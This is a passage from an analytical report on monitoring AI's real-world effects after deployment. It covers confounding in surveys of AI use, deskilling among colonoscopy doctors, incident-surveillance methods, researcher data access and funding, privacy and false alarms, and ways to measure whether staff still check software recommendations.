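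As AI use spreads, the people who still avoid it become less typical. In an American survey that Parikh and colleagues analysed, 73% of adults without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with at least a bachelor's degree. Education strongly affects health, so a simple comparison of users with non-users could make AI look protective.

People who don't use AI may still be exposed to it. Parikh and colleagues distinguish personal exposure, which comes from using AI directly, from ambient exposure, which comes from living among institutions that use it. For example, an insurer may use AI to assess the claim of someone who has never opened a chatbot.

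Colonoscopy trials may already overstate the benefit of AI. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. Budzyń and colleagues ask whether some of that gap arose because doctors who had used AI became worse at finding adenomas without it. Zhou thinks this idea is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had used AI before.

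If everyone in a country had the same exposure to AI, researchers could not find its effect by comparing people within that country. They would have to rely on earlier trends or on countries with different rules. But exposure will probably still vary by amount and purpose, so researchers can compare heavy with light users. They can also ask a random half of volunteers to stop using AI for a month. That might reveal an effect on mood, but it could miss an effect on skills, because a programmer who never learned to debug would not learn to in that time.

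Schools, hospitals and employers can still test how well people perform a particular task without AI before its use becomes routine. These early measurements are especially valuable because no one can collect them later.

### Proposals and control of the data

Researchers called on governments to coordinate this work before most of the current evidence existed. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) warned that governments and the public had very little information about how people used AI or how it affected society.

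Two proposals from April 2026 try to get more from incident reports. A raw count of incidents depends on the level of reporting, the amount of AI use and the harm per use. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) separates these factors and compares the trend in harm with the trend in exposure. If incidents double while use triples, for example, harm per use has fallen by a third, provided that reporting has not changed. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) borrows methods from disease surveillance to adjust for the amount of use, correct for late reports and distinguish a steady background of harm from a surge. Both methods would improve existing counts, but neither can detect harms that nobody reported.

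*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) looks for early signs of harm on social media, using software to sort large numbers of posts by type of harm. This could alert researchers to a new problem before journalists notice it, as the drug-court judge in Florida noticed the switch to heroin. But people can only post about harms they recognise, and graduates who miss out on jobs because of AI seldom know that AI was the reason.

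Better access to companies' own data would help more. Reiter (2026) observes in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs* that usage data and feedback currently go only to the vendors, who treat them as commercially sensitive. Parikh and colleagues want governments to require data-sharing and independent audits. They also propose registries of AI exposure, modelled on the networks that monitor the side effects of medicines.

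The Center for Humane Technology, an American campaign group, recommends a shared system based partly on Sentinel, which the FDA uses to monitor drug safety. In Sentinel, hospitals and insurers keep their own records, and researchers send them questions and receive only the answers. Researchers could use a similar system to compare how people use different companies' chatbots. On its own, it could not link the hours someone spends using a chatbot to a later hospital admission, because the chatbot company does not have the hospital's records.

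As an alternative, the group proposes that users donate their conversations. This does not require the companies' cooperation, but donors may not be typical users. The Human Line Project, a Canadian organisation, has collected almost 450 accounts of delusional episodes (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*). Its founder estimates that only about 5% of the conversations began with someone seeking therapy, but warns of selection bias. Even so, the estimate suggests that researchers shouldn't study only people who use chatbots for therapy.

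European law may soon give researchers access to data on diffuse AI harms. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that approved researchers will be able to request data to study systemic risks, which include effects on mental wellbeing. The obligations begin in January 2027, but it is unclear how far they will cover conversations that involve no web search. Separate research requests would also not amount to surveillance unless OpenAI had to supply the same measures every year.

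Funding can compromise researchers' independence even when they have the data. In September 2026 OpenAI invited applications for $5 million in grants to study how AI affects people aged 13 to 17. SmarterArticles reports that the criteria reward projects able to produce trustworthy findings, whether or not those findings favour AI companies. That is better than having no such rule, but OpenAI still chooses the recipients. It would be safer for companies to pay into a fund that a public research body controls, with a guarantee that researchers can publish whatever they find.

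### Privacy, cost and false alarms

People tell chatbots things they would not tell a doctor, so the privacy objection is serious. If users thought an official might read their messages, some might stop seeking help. But most of the studies described here do not need the messages. The suicide example would need only hours of use, the product version and a diagnosis. Studies of what a chatbot wrote do need transcripts, which users could consent to share. Even coded records can identify someone with an unusual history, so the office that matches them would need legal limits on their use and penalties for misuse.

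The cost of monitoring depends largely on the outcome being tracked. Parikh and colleagues believe that existing surveys of digital health and the digital economy could include AI questions at modest extra cost. Linking records for a million people would be more expensive, and someone would have to maintain the link for years. Governments could begin with surveys of common problems and reserve record linkage for outcomes such as suicide. But if they waited for survey evidence of harm before designing the link, they might lose the baseline.

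Monitoring many outcomes will also produce some false alarms by chance. Analysts can reduce these by naming their main outcomes in advance and requiring data from a second year or another country to confirm a finding. The suicide result, an excess of 3.7 standard deviations, would arise by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons, so it would pass a much stricter test.

Stricter tests do not protect against bias, however, and they can delay a response to a real harm. The Polish colonoscopy result passed the usual statistical test, yet nobody knows whether AI caused the fall. A hospital could reasonably check its doctors' unassisted results without withdrawing the software, because a cheap, reversible step needs less certainty than a ban.

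### Harms without an agreed unit

Some possible harms are hard to count. One is a gradual loss of human influence, in which people formally remain in charge but increasingly accept what AI systems recommend. Influence has no agreed unit of measurement, and a single index could seem more precise than it is.

The best reply is to measure particular parts of the problem without adding them up. A benefits office could record how often staff overrule its software, how long they spend on each case and how many rejected applicants win an appeal. These figures need careful interpretation. If staff overruled 10% of recommendations one year and 4% the next, the software might have improved, or staff might have stopped checking.

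An office that uses software recommendations could test how well its staff check them by adding some cases with known mistakes. If staff caught 80 of 100 mistakes in the first year and only 50 in the second, their checking would have become worse, regardless of any changes in the software. The office could also ask staff to decide some cases before they see the recommendation, to find out whether they can still do the work alone.

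Such tests would miss influence that people lose outside any one office, for instance if officials stopped considering policies their software never suggested. They also would not show how much human influence is desirable, since people may sensibly delegate work to a system that does it better. A government could still choose which decisions it wants people to be able to make for themselves, and test that ability every year.
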